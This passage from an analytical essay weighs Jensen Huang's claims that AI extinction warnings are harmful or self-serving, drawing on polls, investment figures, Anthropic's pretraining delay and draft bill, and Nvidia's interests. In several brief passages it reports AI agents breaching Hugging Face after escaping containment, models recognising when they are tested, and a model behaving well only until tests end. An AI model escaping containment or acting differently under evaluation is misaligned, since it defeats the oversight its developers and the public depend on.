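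These studies stop before 2026, and extinction may well take up more of the conversation now. In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon's resignation post had more than 100 million views within days. A similar post by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024, had 6.1 million. But Coxon resigned eight months after Huang complained about the 90%.

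### Fear and investment

Investment in AI rose quickly during the years of the loudest warnings. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta together spent roughly $150 billion on buildings and equipment in 2023, the year of both open letters. They spent about $230 billion in 2024 and about $400 billion in 2025. Some of this went on things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses, but AI data centres account for much of the increase.

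Spending on safety research is far smaller and harder to count, because AI companies don't publish full figures for their safety work. Charitable funding for AI safety was roughly $100 million in 2024, according to informal estimates. In April 2023, a month after the pause letter, the British government announced £100 million for a taskforce that later became the AI Security Institute. Warnings probably helped raise some of this money, since the foundations that fund safety research do so largely because they take the danger seriously.

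These trends can't show what would have happened without the warnings. ChatGPT attracted so much money that investment could have boomed even while fear put some investors off. Contrary to Huang, some critics of the warnings argue that talk of existential risk attracts investment by advertising AI's power. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers a simpler explanation: ChatGPT brought in the money, and the rapid development that followed made people more worried.

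Lichtenberg cites a Data Center Watch count showing that local opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 data-centre projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first quarter of 2026. But people had ordinary reasons to object, such as rising electricity rates, which worried 77% of respondents in one survey. Opinion turned against data centres in February and March, about six months before Coxon's and Amodei's warnings. Earlier warnings may have made people more suspicious of the industry, but nobody has shown that those warnings stopped a particular project.

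Huang's claim also depends on extra investment making AI safer. If new money followed the split he described to Ezra Klein, with about 80% going to capability, an extra $10 billion would put at most $2 billion into safety work and $8 billion into new capability that safety researchers would have to deal with. When Leike left OpenAI, which was attracting enormous investment, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

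### Whether fear stops people using AI

Americans have been using AI more while remaining worried about it. According to NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), the share who used it every day at work rose from 15% in April 2025 to 23% that November, and the share who never used it at work fell from 58% to 45%. Use at home grew at a similar pace, and by 2026 about a quarter of adults were using chatbots daily, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026).

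Adoption might have grown even faster if people had been less afraid. But if fear were a strong deterrent, we would expect the most frightened people to use AI least, and an earlier YouGov poll found the reverse. Among people who used AI tools somewhat or very often, 63% were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) describes a similar pattern between countries, which the polling company Gallup calls the "Paradox of the Worried West". Wealthy countries with many daily users tend to be more fearful about the future.

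This doesn't mean that fear makes people use AI. Using AI may make people more afraid by showing them how capable it is, or people who follow technology news may both use AI more and hear more warnings. A better test would be to show extinction warnings to a random half of a large group and then record how much everyone used AI over the following months. The closest large experiments, by the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, measured 19 outcomes, but not willingness to use AI.

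### The radiologists

Huang's best example of a harmful warning is about radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training them. He said it was "completely obvious" that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, though he added that it might take ten.

In 2025 American training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in radiology, according to an article by Deena Mousa in the magazine Works in Progress. Hospitals were struggling to fill vacancies, and radiologists earned about 48% more on average than in 2015. The New York Times reported that the Mayo Clinic, a hospital group that uses a lot of AI, had 55% more radiologists than when Hinton made his prediction. If medical schools had taken his advice, the shortage would have been much worse.

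AI did become good at recognising many diseases in scans, but this didn't make radiologists unnecessary. In one study that Mousa cites, radiologists spent only about a third of their time interpreting images. They also talk to patients and other doctors, and when scans become quicker to read, hospitals can order more of them. Huang makes a similar argument about software engineers. Ma reports that he distinguishes the task of writing code from the job's purpose, solving problems, and says the demand for code is far from fixed. Hinton told the New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and got the timing wrong, but not the direction.

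Some evidence suggests that such predictions put people off. In a survey of 322 Canadian medical students published in 2019, about a sixth of those who would otherwise have made radiology their first choice said they wouldn't consider it because of anxiety about AI. The students reported only their intentions, and Hinton was one of many people making such predictions. Still, this is the best support for any of Huang's four claims. However, the warning was about jobs, and the students were worried about their careers.

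Hinton's mistake is a good reason to be cautious about his dates, and about anyone who moves straight from what AI can do in a test to what it will do to society. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that organisations take a long time to adopt new technology, which fits what happened in radiology better than Hinton's prediction did. Anyone whose forecast of catastrophe depends on institutions handing control to AI very quickly should take that into account.

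But hospitals kept their radiologists because patients still needed them and because administrators, regulators and insurers could decide how to use the software. People who warn about loss of control are worried about a system that would ignore such decisions. Hinton's error also affects only how much weight to give his views. Someone who feared extinction only because of Hinton's estimate of 10% or 20% should now be less confident in that estimate, but would need other evidence before settling on a lower number.

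### Whether extinction warnings distract from other harms

Some researchers who study discrimination and misinformation argue that warnings of future extinction do a different kind of damage, by taking attention away from the harm AI is doing now. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 from the United States and 1,500 from Britain, and the third 4,800 Americans.

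Hoes and Gilardi divided the participants into four groups. One read the headlines and opening text of five news stories about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read about present harms such as bias, and another about AI's benefits, while a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing would not affect the results. Participants then rated how likely AI was to cause various outcomes and how much those outcomes would matter.

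The extinction headlines made people more worried about extinction, raising their ratings of AI's capacity to cause such a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. But the headlines didn't consistently make people less worried about present harms. In the first experiment, ratings of AI's capacity to cause those harms also rose, by 0.18 points. Participants considered the present harms more likely than the existential ones, whatever they had read.

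One result did suggest that the warnings distract people from immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read the extinction headlines rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After a correction for the large number of comparisons, the difference was just short of statistical significance. It didn't reappear in the larger third experiment, where the rating rose slightly, so it was probably chance.

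The participants read a few headlines once and answered straight away, so the experiments can't show what years of warnings do. They also can't show how warnings affect the people who decide funding and write laws. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, accepts that the result is evidence against the claim that warnings distract individuals, but notes that it leaves open what happens to funding and regulators' attention. A research council with a fixed budget may have to choose between two projects even if the public worries about both.

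### What Americans think, and whether the warnings caused it

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that in a late September 2026 poll of 2,140 American adults, 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) thought it was developing too quickly. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) adds that about eight in ten adults considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers.

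The wording of a question can affect such results, so *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five surveys that asked about AI in different ways. It used only surveys that recruited people at random, because polls that anyone can join may be badly biased. More people were negative than positive in all five. In Pew's survey, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI, 9% were more excited than concerned, and many of the rest chose the middle answer.

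Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73% of respondents said they were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. But when asked to choose, 52% were more worried about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents doing so by themselves.

If leaders' warnings had caused this unease, we would expect it to grow after the most prominent warnings. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* shows that the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, then barely changed for three years. Both open letters came out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, but ChatGPT also became widely known in that period, so the figures can't separate the effect of the warnings from that of the product.

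A narrower question allows a better comparison. On 3 April 2023, after the pause letter but before the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, YouGov (2023) found that 46% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending the human race. When YouGov (2023) asked again in November, almost six months after the statement, the figure was 43%. Concern may have risen in June and faded by November, but the statement, which the heads of the leading AI companies signed, seems to have had no lasting effect.

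The warnings of September 2026 also seem to have changed general attitudes very little. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* reported in February that 63% of Americans held that view, almost the same as the 64% in the late September poll, though the two polls worded the question differently. Quinnipiac asked in both March and September whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives. The share who expected more harm was 55% before the warnings and 53% after them.

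Fear of extinction from AI has grown since 2023, but not among conservatives. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals but was nearly unchanged among conservatives, at 45% and then 44%. If experts' arguments were the main cause, we might expect some increase in both groups. The difference suggests that party politics matters too, perhaps because a Republican president has embraced the AI industry and dismissed the warnings. Liberals may also have paid more attention to the experts.

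Worry about jobs has a clearer trend. The share of Americans who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026, according to Quinnipiac University Poll (2026). Executives such as Amodei have predicted heavy job losses, which may have contributed, but people could also see what AI was doing at work. They may also have doubted what the executives said, since 74% of respondents to Quinnipiac's September poll had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

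Believing an extinction warning also doesn't seem to change people's priorities much. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters that Jain describes in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, 27% thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), some of whom work for organisations that campaign on AI, concluded that messages about extinction had failed to mobilise people. Nearer harms such as unemployment and damage to mental health raised more concern. Huang's worry about frightened voters therefore fits warnings about jobs better than warnings about extinction.

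### The damage that reassurance can do

On 31 March 2009, after months of small tremors around the Italian city of L'Aquila, an official from the national civil protection department told residents there was no danger. He agreed with a journalist that they could relax over a glass of wine. Six days later an earthquake killed more than 300 people. Some families testified that their relatives would normally have gone outside after a tremor but had stayed indoors because of the official's advice. The courts convicted him of manslaughter over some of the deaths.

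Small tremors seldom lead to a large earthquake, so the official would have been right to say that one was unlikely. His mistake was to tell people there was no danger when they could easily have taken a precaution. Huang's "0%" carries a similar risk if officials take it literally.

Warnings can also lead governments to do harm. In 1976 the United States vaccinated about 45 million people against a swine flu epidemic that never came. Officials stopped the programme after some recipients developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease that can cause paralysis. The danger of an epidemic was real enough to investigate, but the government committed to mass vaccination before it knew whether the virus was spreading.

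*Big bang, low bar* is a reply to critics who want less discussion of existential risk. The essay was prompted partly by a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that called "fearmongering narratives" about existential risk unconstructive. It sets out the principle that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. This principle doesn't determine which precautions are worth taking, and a bad precaution can do damage of its own.

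Nobody has measured whether Huang's reassurance has made companies or officials less careful, or how much investment the warnings have deterred. So far he has not persuaded most of the public. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. Persuading officials matters more, since they decide whether to require such standards, and President Trump already shares Huang's view of the warnings.

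False reassurance can also be harder to correct than a false warning. A company can build a data centre later if a false warning delays it, although patients may die waiting for a medicine that AI would have helped to discover. But a laboratory that puts off work on containment because of false reassurance may not have time to do it once an agent has escaped.

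## Who gains from warnings and who gains from reassurance

Huang also says that the people who warn about AI have something to gain. In January, according to Slashdot, he said only that chief executives were "advocating for themselves". Later in 2026 he made more specific accusations, but the motive he alleged kept changing.

### What Huang thinks they want

In July Huang told Axios that some companies hoped the government would create "regulations to their advantage". On 10 September, at a Goldman Sachs conference, he said that people were talking so much about cybersecurity because the industry was about to launch some products. "What better way to create demand than to create a problem?" he asked, according to Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*.

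Later that month he told CBS that the warnings made no sense to him coming from those people, "so they must be doing it for ulterior reasons". He overlooked the simpler possibility that they believed what they were saying. Hong also quotes him as saying that the companies were "asking to be relieved of the laws we do have" rather than asking for more.

A company could want both favourable new rules and an exemption from old ones, but evidence that it wants one is not evidence that it wants the other. The remark about cybersecurity is the easiest to test. It might explain why a company exaggerates the danger of hacking, but it does not explain warnings of human extinction well, because no security product claims to prevent that. OpenAI's agents really had hacked Hugging Face, so the industry did not have to create the problem. Nvidia also released its own system for controlling rogue agents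 18 days after the conference, and part of that system runs on Nvidia's processors. Hong points out that more security against such agents would also increase demand for chips. If having a remedy to sell discredits other companies' warnings, it also discredits Nvidia's.

### How rules could protect the leading companies

The accusation from July is about regulatory capture. In 1971 George Stigler argued that industries generally acquire regulation for their own benefit, partly because it can keep new competitors out.

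Fixed costs are one way this happens. Suppose a law requires every AI developer to spend $20 million a year on tests, audits and lawyers. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion, but 40% for a startup that takes in $50 million. The large company might even gain more than it spends if the law drives away enough competitors.

Licensing can have a similar effect. A newcomer has to wait for permission while established companies keep selling, and regulators who rely on those companies for expertise may write the companies' existing practices into the standard.

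Limits on open models would help companies that charge for access to their own. In July, Axios reported, officials in Washington were considering whether to restrict powerful open models from China. One official accused the Chinese startup Moonshot AI of building its Kimi model by distilling Anthropic's technology, which means training a model on another model's answers. Even if the government had good security reasons for restricting Kimi, Anthropic would benefit from having one less competitor. Nvidia has the opposite interest, because anyone who runs an open model needs chips.

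Lawmakers can write rules that avoid much of this. California's 2025 law on advanced AI, for example, puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so small startups avoid most of the cost. Whether a law would "suffocate startups", as Huang put it on No Priors, depends on its terms.

A law that helps big companies may also have sincere supporters. The economist Bruce Yandle illustrated this in 1983 with American laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported them on moral grounds, and bootleggers supported them because they could sell illegal alcohol while the shops were closed. The bootleggers' profits were a good reason to read these laws carefully, but they were irrelevant to whether alcohol was harmful.

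### Warnings that cost the people who gave them

People who warn about AI only for profit would probably stop once they lose more than they gain by it. So the sacrifices people make in order to warn others are better evidence of their motives than their statements are.

Jacob Coxon, who warned in September that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, resigned from Anthropic after four months. Employees must stay six months before they own any of their shares, so he left with none. Mills quotes him as saying he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still holds shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, but a warning that led governments to restrict AI would probably reduce their value. His post also made him famous, which some people would consider a reward. Even so, his resignation is strong evidence against the accusation in his own case, though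 weaker evidence about the executives who stayed.

Many of their employees have also asked for help in slowing down. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the July statement that Ezra Klein cited in his interview with Huang, has 1,386 signatories. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Many of them presumably own shares whose value depends on rapid progress. But signing is a much smaller sacrifice than resigning, and they asked for the means to slow down without demanding that anyone use them.

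Sam Altman's conduct is harder to interpret. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), he said that the Hugging Face breach had forced OpenAI to pause training, and later that developers might have to slow down so that society could prepare. The pause delayed OpenAI, but any company might stop to investigate after such an embarrassing accident, whatever its leaders thought about extinction. Fortune (2026) quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, as calling the companies' temporary slowdowns "a good first step". Adler wanted predictable slowdowns that outsiders could verify, and thought the companies still lacked serious preventative controls.

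Both OpenAI and Anthropic were also preparing to sell shares to the public. Boak (2026) reported in June, in *Jensen Huang on his relationship with Trump*, that each might be worth more than $1 trillion once public. A warning that AI could overpower humanity might attract investors by making the technology sound impressive, but it might also frighten them because it invites regulation and lawsuits. The share sales alone don't show which effect the companies expected.

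### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company wanted to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers someone would need to steal to copy the model. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) adds that more than 100 technical employees were moving to projects such as alignment. Anthropic's existing models stayed on sale.

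*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling the six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead of a competitor, the delay would use up about half of its lead.

The effect on the danger seems much smaller. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Lifland (2026) reports a model-based estimate from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is so small because Anthropic's researchers can keep working with their existing models while the new one is held back.

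Those two or three days measure how much safer the delay makes the world, but the six weeks are a better guide to what it costs Anthropic. A company may lose customers if its next product is six weeks late, even if AI as a whole advances at nearly the same speed. That cost matters more for judging Anthropic's motives, so the delay is evidence against Huang's accusation. The evidence is only moderate because outsiders can't easily tell how much revenue Anthropic gave up or whether the training would otherwise have started on time.

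Amodei also promised that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic would not use it for research on making AI more capable. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates, using the AI Futures Project's model, that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Amodei wanted the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, and the paper estimates that 60 days would delay superintelligence by about four months. He had written in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, which is much more time than his proposal would gain by this estimate.

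Some of the people most worried about AI criticized Anthropic for offering to slow down so little. Häggström's (2026) *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* compared the company to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon who offers to slow down to 85. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who thought Amodei wanted to go at full speed, had already said in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* that an earlier proposal from the company was not "a genuine call to slow down".

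But a company can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still refuse to do so alone. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by competing whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither competed. If Anthropic stopped and OpenAI did not, Anthropic would lose its business and the danger might hardly change. Anthropic could then reasonably keep racing while lobbying for a rule that applied to everyone. A company that only pretended to want such a rule would also keep racing, so racing doesn't show whether Anthropic is sincere, and the rules it asks for are better evidence.

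### Anthropic's draft law

On 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Many AI safety campaigners thought it was weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which a Republican and a Democrat had introduced in July.

Anthropic's draft would let the government block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. It would also have to involve more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model.

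Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, reports that under the draft bill the court would not have to defer to the department's judgment and would have to consider how an order would hurt the developer. Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode objected that the draft did not require the court to consider the harm from leaving the model alone.

Both bills would require outside evaluators to examine the companies' models, but under Anthropic's draft the evaluators could certify themselves. A company could pay its own evaluator as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits. The draft would also override some state laws while giving the Commerce Department no power to set stricter standards later. In June,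 Anthropic had asked Congress not to block state laws unless it passed a "rigorous" federal one (Sunil, 2026, *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*).

Hashim thought Anthropic's business interests had prevailed over its concern for safety, though he preferred its draft's provisions on company security and on models that escape containment to those in the FRONTIER Act. He also saw the draft as an attempt by the company to protect itself from a hostile government. Anthropic had some reason to fear the government, because in June the Trump administration had placed export controls on its newest models, and the company had shut off public access to them.

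Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's dealings with the federal government, replied that the draft put some of the company's existing proposals into legal language and left out others it would like to see in law. He admitted that its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, was not satisfied, because lawmakers treat a bill that a company circulates as what the company is asking for.

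Anthropic's draft is the best evidence for Huang's claim in July that companies want regulations to their advantage. It would also override state laws, which gives some support to his complaint in September that they want relief from existing regulations. But it doesn't fit the theory that companies exaggerate the danger to burden their competitors, because self-certified evaluators and cheap audits would be easy on startups as well as on Anthropic. A company using fear to keep out newcomers would be more likely to ask for expensive licences and a powerful regulator. The FRONTIER Act's critics could more plausibly accuse it of keeping out newcomers, and Anthropic's draft was weaker than the act.

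By the end of November Amodei had gone further, proposing in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) principles for a law that would let the government block both a model's release and its training inside a company. Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine each frontier model. These proposals address the main complaints about the October draft, but general principles commit Anthropic to less than the text of a bill would.

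He also explained that concern for safety helps his company recruit. Many recruits choose Anthropic for its responsible practices, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, which makes those companies more interested in adopting the same practices. Anthropic's warnings could therefore be sincere and still be good for business.

### What Nvidia gains from reassurance

Nvidia's interests are at least as large. It was worth about $5 trillion in June, and it supplies chips to both Anthropic and OpenAI, whose leaders Huang criticises. If those companies trained fewer or smaller models, they would need fewer chips.

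Huang can praise some safety measures without risking sales, such as testing and monitoring AI systems, which also take computing power. But Lifland and his colleagues want to cap how much computing power companies use for AI research, which could directly reduce demand for Nvidia's best chips.

Nvidia also has a lot at stake in China. It opposed the Biden administration's export controls, which restricted it from selling its chips there, and Huang argued that China would respond by developing its own. Amodei wants the United States to work with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". Anyone who accepts Amodei's view of the danger therefore has a reason to support a policy that takes customers away from Nvidia. Huang's argument about Chinese chips could still be correct, since controls do encourage China to replace what it can't buy.

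Nvidia has also invested in companies that buy its chips. If it puts $1 billion into an AI company that spends the money on Nvidia hardware, Nvidia gets both a sale and a share of a company whose value depends on the AI boom continuing. Critics call these deals circular because they can make demand look larger than it is. Huang replied at the Goldman Sachs conference, "We put in one, and a hundred comes back in." If that ratio is even roughly right, the investments account for little of Nvidia's revenue, but they still give it another reason to want investors to remain optimistic.

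Huang's access to President Trump is unusual too. Boak writes that it began with a dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's club in Florida, and that Air Force One later stopped in Alaska to pick up Huang for a state visit to China. Huang said the president "calls me in the middle of the night" to talk about jobs, industry and national security. Senator Elizabeth Warren complained that Huang had time for a dinner costing $1 million a head but not to testify to a Senate committee.

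During this friendship the administration allowed Nvidia to resume selling some AI chips to China. Huang's reassurances about AI may not have won him that decision, as Trump had his own reasons to want exports. The administration has not always been lenient, and in July the Commerce Department was investigating possible breaches of the export rules involving Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Still, Huang has had a much easier time in Washington than Amodei, whose company has fought the Pentagon and the White House. If Amodei meant his warnings to win favours from this government, they have worked badly.

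Erik Gordon, a business professor at the University of Michigan, told Axios that "you can't ignore that [Huang is] talking his own book", a traders' phrase for recommending what you already own. But Gordon thought it wrong to call Huang merely self-serving, because Huang was "genuinely a techno-optimist". He added that Huang would be more credible if he spent more time explaining why particular fears were mistaken.

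Gordon's judgment is plausible, though Huang's conduct can't confirm it the way Coxon's resignation confirmed his own sincerity. A chip seller who believes that AI is safe will act much like one who only says so. Huang hasn't had to give up money for his belief, because the belief suits his business. He has taken some small risks, such as calling the warnings of important customers irresponsible and saying that laboratories should close if they can't contain their experiments. Neither remark seems to have cost Nvidia any sales.

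### Testimony and argument

A speaker's interest in a claim matters most when people have to take the speaker's word for it. Suppose someone puts the chance of a catastrophe at 10%, then hears a chief executive warn of one. If the executive would give that warning 90% of the time when the danger was real and 30% of the time when it wasn't, Bayes' rule raises the estimate to 25%. If warnings are so good for business that the executive would give one 75% of the time when there was no danger, the estimate rises only to about 12%.

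Huang's reassurance is weaker evidence for the same reason. If he would reassure people whether or not AI was dangerous, his doing so should hardly change anyone's estimate of the risk. Testimony is more informative when it goes against the speaker's interest. Coxon's warning did, and so, to a lesser degree, did Huang's admission in May that the industry still had "a lot of technology yet to invent" before AI was safe.

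An argument doesn't depend on the speaker in this way. Security experts can check Amodei's claim that a more capable swarm of agents could build a botnet by examining how such an attack would work, and engineers can check Huang's claim that better containment would have prevented the Hugging Face breach. Knowing that Amodei sells AI models and Huang sells chips doesn't change what they find.

In practice the two are harder to separate, because many arguments about AI rely on facts that only the companies know. Coxon told Mills that models now regularly recognise when they are being tested. Outsiders can study this in released models, but for the newest ones they mostly have to trust the companies. A company can also mislead people without saying anything false, by publishing only the results that suit it. Amodei's proposal to give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees would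 help with both problems, and Anthropic has begun working with some. Even people who suspect his motives would benefit, since they would no longer have to rely on his word.

### The rules Huang wants

Huang's policy proposals are also arguments, and they need to be judged without regard to Nvidia's share price. He thinks governments should apply existing laws before writing new ones for AI, and he wants officials to consult more than "one or two" chief executives. At the G20 event in September he said they should regulate "actual and pragmatic harm" and leave "hypothetical, theoretical harm" alone.

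Huang doesn't oppose all regulation. In June he told Boak that AI needed some government rules and safety standards, but that officials had to be very specific about a risk before using export controls against it.

His advice to consult more people is sound, but it may not lead officials to his conclusion. Many AI researchers who don't run companies put the chance of extinction or a similarly permanent disaster at 5% or more.

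Existing law deals well with many harms from AI. If a faulty product injures someone, the victim can sue, and the prospect of paying damages gives the company a reason to be careful. This wouldn't work for extinction, which would leave no court to award damages and nobody to receive them, and it works poorly for other very large disasters because a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion is running a 1% risk of causing $100 trillion of damage. The company can lose only its own value, so its expected loss is $10 billion. It would have no financial reason to spend $50 billion on removing the risk, even though doing so would prevent $1 trillion in expected damage.

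The same problem affects Huang's rule about scenarios that have not materialised. Regulators can wait for a harm to happen if people can survive it and put it right. Huang told Boak that society had adapted to cars in this way, with pavements and crossings. But regulators have to act before an irreversible harm happens. Aircraft, Huang's other favourite comparison, suit his rule less well. Manufacturers have to satisfy regulators before a new model carries passengers, partly by showing what would happen in failures that have never occurred.

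Huang's rule guards against a real problem. People can imagine any number of disasters, and a government that acted on all of them could stop almost any technology, including medicines that would have saved lives. Officials need some way to decide which imagined disasters to take seriously.

One approach is to agree in advance on smaller events that would trigger stricter rules. For example, a law could require that if a model escapes its test environment, the developer must show that it has fixed the containment before training a more capable one. Huang could accept such a rule without giving up his principle, because regulators would be responding to a real event. The Hugging Face breach would already qualify. The rule would fail if nobody could reverse the first serious escape, or if a model recognised that it was being tested and behaved well until the tests were over.
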